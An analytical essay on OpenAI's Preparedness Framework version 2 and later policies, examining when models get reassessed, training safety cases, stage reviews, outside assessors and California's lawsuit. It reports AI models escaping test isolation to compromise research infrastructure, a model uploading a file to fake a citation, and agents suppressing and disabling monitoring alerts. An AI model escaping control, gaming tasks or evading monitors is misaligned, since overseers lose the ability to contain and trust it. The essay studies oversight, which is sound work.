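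Coggins and colleagues first compared the framework's priorities with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks from the research literature. They then examined what OpenAI Leadership, the SAG and the board's Safety and Security Committee are expected to do under the framework.

Coggins and colleagues first find that OpenAI requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks but does not require evaluation of any. They count 21 of the catalogue's 24 risk categories as lower priorities. This count is less damaging than it sounds, because the catalogue includes risks such as unequal performance across groups and environmental harm, while OpenAI wrote this policy for catastrophes. They also acknowledge that OpenAI tests for several other risks outside the framework.

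Critics claim that OpenAI demands nothing, partly because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is equally true of the 2023 version and of any policy a company could publish. The framework lets Leadership decide without the SAG but still requires every covered model to undergo the scalable evaluations, so the critics go too far when they say it allows Leadership to bypass risk evaluations.

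Their second finding is that version 2 encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. They infer this from the removal of the lower levels. "Allows" would be more accurate than "encourages", and the 2023 version already allowed it. The criticism is still partly fair, because version 2 requires no specific safeguards for a model that only gives existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat, which the old biology scale rated medium.

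Their third finding is that the chief executive can deploy even more dangerous systems, especially if rivals do. They are right that Leadership has the final say, but the 2023 version gave it the same power in almost the same words. They also say that Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, citing a May 2024 announcement, but he had left it by that September, a year before they published. The board's oversight was therefore more independent than they thought, though it still depended on directors being willing to overrule him.

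Coggins and colleagues' standard is fair as a warning to anyone who relies on OpenAI's models. They give the example of Australia's public service, which uses software built on those models and cannot assume that the framework will protect it. OpenAI can change the framework's text whenever it likes, and was doing so by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Bogen similarly concluded that "voluntary commitments only go so far".

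The standard is much less useful for judging whether OpenAI wrote a good policy or whether the revision made it worse, because both versions would fail it, as would a far stricter one. A guarantee has to come from outside the document, for instance from a regulator that can impose penalties. Coggins and colleagues say they did not study how the framework interacts with regulation.

A voluntary policy is better judged by whether someone could tell if the company had broken it. The old promises of a monthly report and a yearly drill do fairly well, because an employee could check whether each had happened on time, even though OpenAI had left itself room to change the schedule. The 2x trigger would have done well too if OpenAI had defined effective compute. The "periodic" deep dives in version 2 do badly, because OpenAI could go two years without one, release dozens of updates in that time,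 and still say it was following the policy.

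## What makes OpenAI reassess a model between releases?

Version 2 of the framework sets no fixed interval for retesting a model. After a release, OpenAI promises to review the model's safeguards if it finds evidence that they are failing. During development, it will test a checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that the unfinished model could already pose a severe risk. Apart from these cases and the periodic deep dives, the framework requires testing only when OpenAI prepares to deploy something.

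A model can become more dangerous without any change by OpenAI, because other people write better scaffolds and discover new jailbreaks. Suppose a model scored 50% at launch on a test with an indicative threshold of 60%, and six months later someone publishes a scaffold that raises its score to 62%. The coverage rule does not apply, because OpenAI has not deployed anything new. The promise to review failing safeguards does not apply either, because a model below High needs no Safeguards Report. A deep dive might reveal the change, but only if OpenAI chose to run one on an old model.

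The promise is more useful for models at High, where monitoring gives OpenAI steady evidence, but that evidence covers only the failures someone notices. A monitor that catches 95% of familiar attacks and misses every new kind would appear to work well. Scheduled tests with new kinds of attack would be a better way to find this problem.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has more definite rules for the Model Report. OpenAI promises to update this report, after a new risk assessment, if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting a model's risks. The three examples given are further post-training that changes the model's capabilities, use of the model or integration into OpenAI's own systems that increases the risk, and a serious incident. The second example is a useful addition because it covers an unchanged model that has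 gained access to more of the company's infrastructure.

This promise applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. That probably includes most of the models OpenAI sells, but may exclude some that only its staff use. The document as a whole covers internal models "in some cases", when the risk is that a model will get around the people and systems overseeing it.

OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models, but it could make that decision by rereading old results. It may run optional "light touch" evaluations, including when it suspects that a model's risks have changed. These would provide new evidence with little effort, but OpenAI does not promise to run them before each decision.

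There are three exceptions, and any one of them is enough to make an update unnecessary:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

The first exception is too broad, because risk also depends on safeguards. If a new jailbreak cut a model's refusal rate from 95% to 60%, its capabilities would not change, so the exception would apply. OpenAI would presumably still have to update the report under its general promise, but the six-monthly check would not have helped. It is also unclear whether a better scaffold counts as a change in the model's capabilities. It should, since OpenAI treats its test results as only a lower bound on those capabilities.

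The exceptions come directly after the six-monthly decision, so they probably apply only to that decision. If they also applied to the general promise, OpenAI could leave a report unchanged after a serious incident because a new model was three weeks away.

### When the next model is less than a month away

The second exception matters more as releases become more frequent. The table shows how often it could have applied between the launches of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, counting a month as 30 days.

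| Newest model | Days until the next launch | Days on which the next launch was at most 30 days away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 30 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56 | 30 |
| Total | 266 | 148 |

A check on a random day would have had about a 56% chance of falling within the exception:

148 ÷ 266 ≈ 0.56

This assumes that OpenAI knew each launch date a month ahead and that each new model was more capable than the last. GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised programming model, and leaving it out lowers the figure to 45%. OpenAI does not have to choose its check dates at random and could schedule every check shortly before a launch. If it launched a more capable model every four weeks, the exception would always apply.

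The start of the six months also matters. If OpenAI counts from each model's release, none of these models would have reached its first check while it was still the newest, because the longest gap between releases was 77 days. If OpenAI uses fixed dates, the check falls on whichever model is newest at the time. A check on 1 July 2026, for example, would have come eight days before the general release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI could have skipped the update for GPT-5.5.

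The exception makes sense when the new model replaces the old one, since there is little point in revising a report on a model OpenAI is about to withdraw. But old models often remain available. GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT for about nine months, during which OpenAI released several stronger models. The planned launch may also fall through, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did. OpenAI doesn't say that it would then make the update it had skipped. It would be better to apply the exception only when OpenAI will withdraw the older model at launch, and to cancel it if the launch slips.

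### Fixed triggers

Other developers have used triggers that do not depend on a release. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, argued that OpenAI's twofold trigger was wiser. It noted that models had fully acquired one important ability, learning from examples in the prompt, over a fivefold increase in compute, and reasoned that a dangerous change might take a threefold increase or less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared typically called for tests during training and after deployment as well as before it. Under Google DeepMind's plan, as *All the lab's AI safety plans* described it in 2025, senior safety councils would review the company's response when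 a model reached an "alert threshold". A threshold helps only if someone has recently run the test, which a fixed schedule ensures even when no one suspects a problem. A three-month rule would have added little for OpenAI's flagship models, which the company replaced more often than that, but it could catch small gains that accumulate in a cheaper model. These companies revise their policies often, so the rules from 2023 and 2025 may be out of date.

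OpenAI has since proposed fixed triggers for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each capability threshold in a series. OpenAI suggests defining these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

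Perplexity would be a poor trigger for the updates that prompted version 2. InfoCom (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and that its values are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to provide most of the evidence for reasoning models.

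### Training and internal use

Checks before release also miss what a model does while OpenAI is still training it or using it internally. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

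Version 2 addresses this problem mainly through checkpoint testing, which depends on OpenAI's forecasts. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, and that Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A company that underestimates a model is also likely to skip the checkpoint test. The rule is therefore least reliable for models that improve more than OpenAI expected, and those models most need an early test.

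Testing at regular intervals during training would limit the damage from a bad forecast. Suppose a training run lasts ten weeks and the model reaches High at the end of week three. If OpenAI tests it only at the end, the model spends seven weeks at High before anyone knows. With a test every two weeks, OpenAI could find out by the end of week four. An unfinished model may be harder to test because it might not follow instructions reliably, but an early warning is more useful than a more precise result after the run ends.

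Ordinary internal work can also reveal problems that a capability test would miss. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes six incidents that OpenAI made public on 16 September 2026. In one, from October 2025, OpenAI was testing how well a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that. Uploading a file takes no dangerous skill, so this would not have raised the model's score in any Tracked Category. But it is a warning about how the model might behave with better skills and wider access.

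Under the disclosure procedure OpenAI announced with these cases, researchers report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. Those reports could supply the evidence OpenAI needs before it reviews safeguards under version 2. To make sure the reports lead to reviews, OpenAI could require staff to re-review the Safeguards Report after any incident in which a model bypassed a protection listed in it.

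OpenAI has also extended its monitoring. Constantin reports that new classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. It adds about 20% to the computing power required, which is a lot for a company short of computing power, but it gives OpenAI a check on every such training run, whether or not the company has forecast a problem. The monitoring can only catch behaviour that occurs, though, and a model may acquire a particular hacking skill without ever showing it if nothing in training calls for that skill.

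### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated the framework, although in version 2 OpenAI had expected to update it first. OpenAI's 1 September announcement of the rating still linked to the 2025 revision of the framework, and the company had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

OpenAI had stated an expectation, so missing it was not as clear a failure as breaking a promise. The order still matters, because a company that decides on Critical safeguards before it has a Critical model can ask how much protection the danger requires. OpenAI was deciding on them while it prepared Astra for launch, when every additional requirement could have delayed the release.

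In OpenAI's favour, writing rules in advance would have involved a lot of guesswork. Tests on Astra showed which safeguards worked against a model that strong, and nobody could have known that in 2025. OpenAI would have done best to publish provisional requirements early and revise them once there was a model to test. It had some warning, since it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February, less than seven months before Astra reached Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* requires OpenAI to assess that document at least once every 12 months, so a model could go from High to Critical between assessments.

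OpenAI's clearest example of a reassessment that did not depend on a release date came in August. In a post on 18 August, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it attacked its own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Meanwhile, it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

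Testing at a smaller scale first is a good way to rely less on forecasts, because it gives OpenAI some evidence before it creates the more dangerous model. Some uncertainty remains, since a skill or bad behaviour may appear only in the larger run. OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, a requirement that is not in version 2 of the framework.

### Safety cases for training

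OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes how the company might collect that evidence. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants. It said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

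The safety case would cover three defences: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include removing training tasks that reward cheating and using checkpoints from current training runs to attack the sandbox. Under version 2, OpenAI tests a checkpoint to learn how capable the model is. Using the checkpoint to attack the sandbox would also show, before training continues, whether the sandbox can hold that model.

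The review procedure is stricter than the SAG's. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), reports that a colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case would write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and each could veto the run. Version 2 gives the SAG no veto and requires no dissenting report. The vetoes still belong to executives who want the training to succeed, but a run would need all of them to agree.

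The guidelines also have a trigger that version 2 lacks. If someone discovers a problem that might undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would have to activate a plan to pause every affected run. It would also pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Pausing first is the safer default because OpenAI can investigate while the model is inactive. But false alarms would stop expensive training, so staff would have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI says monitors should have high recall, but it would need to check that they keep it.

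The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release, so they would not automatically trigger a new review if a flaw were discovered after training. Mowshowitz was unsure whether they would be enough, but wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. That seems right, particularly for models that never reach the public. According to Bu, OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations.

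### Reviews before each stage

The stage-by-stage safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November fill part of the remaining gap. The review before internal use matters because internal use can give a model much more access. According to ITHome's (2026) summary of OpenAI's account, models now train without live internet access, but a model in internal use may reach the wider internet, staff messages, and the company's code and infrastructure.

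A review at each stage should catch a model that is safe enough for a sandbox but not for OpenAI's own systems. It may be less effective at catching risky updates within a stage. Suppose a coding agent passes its review for internal use and OpenAI then improves it every two weeks for three months. If OpenAI reviews models only when they move to a new stage, the sixth update could be much more capable than the model that passed. OpenAI would need to decide which updates require another review, and it could easily make the same mistakes as with public releases, such as comparing each version only with the one before it.

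OpenAI has at least shown that it will stop work between stages. After the internet-access incident of 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This limits harm once someone has recognised a problem, so its value depends heavily on monitoring.

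Outside assessors may give OpenAI another reason to reassess a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The assessors can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, so they could find problems months before a release.

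In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. He reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. At the pace of launches in the table above, OpenAI would release two flagship models in that time, so the assessors will probably learn more about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models than about any one update. That could still be valuable because a flaw in the monitoring would affect every model that relies on it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

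### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The legal grounds are public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Those two articles and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) don't mention the Preparedness Framework or the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it is unclear whether the complaint cites either one.

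Both could be relevant. Version 2 makes many promises about safety and security, and Bonta calls OpenAI's promises on those subjects deceptive. The policy is voluntary, but a company can still mislead people by publishing a commitment it does not keep. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a firmer basis in California law, but it would be harder to use in a dispute about internal testing because it covers internal models only in some cases.

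Bonta also points to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Under version 2, evidence like this should lead OpenAI to review its safeguards. The company also can't rely on alerts alone to decide when a review is due, since agents may be able to suppress them.

OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. This doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, though it may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers unlawful. Because his case concerns how OpenAI tests its models, the order could require checks during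 development even for models it never releases.
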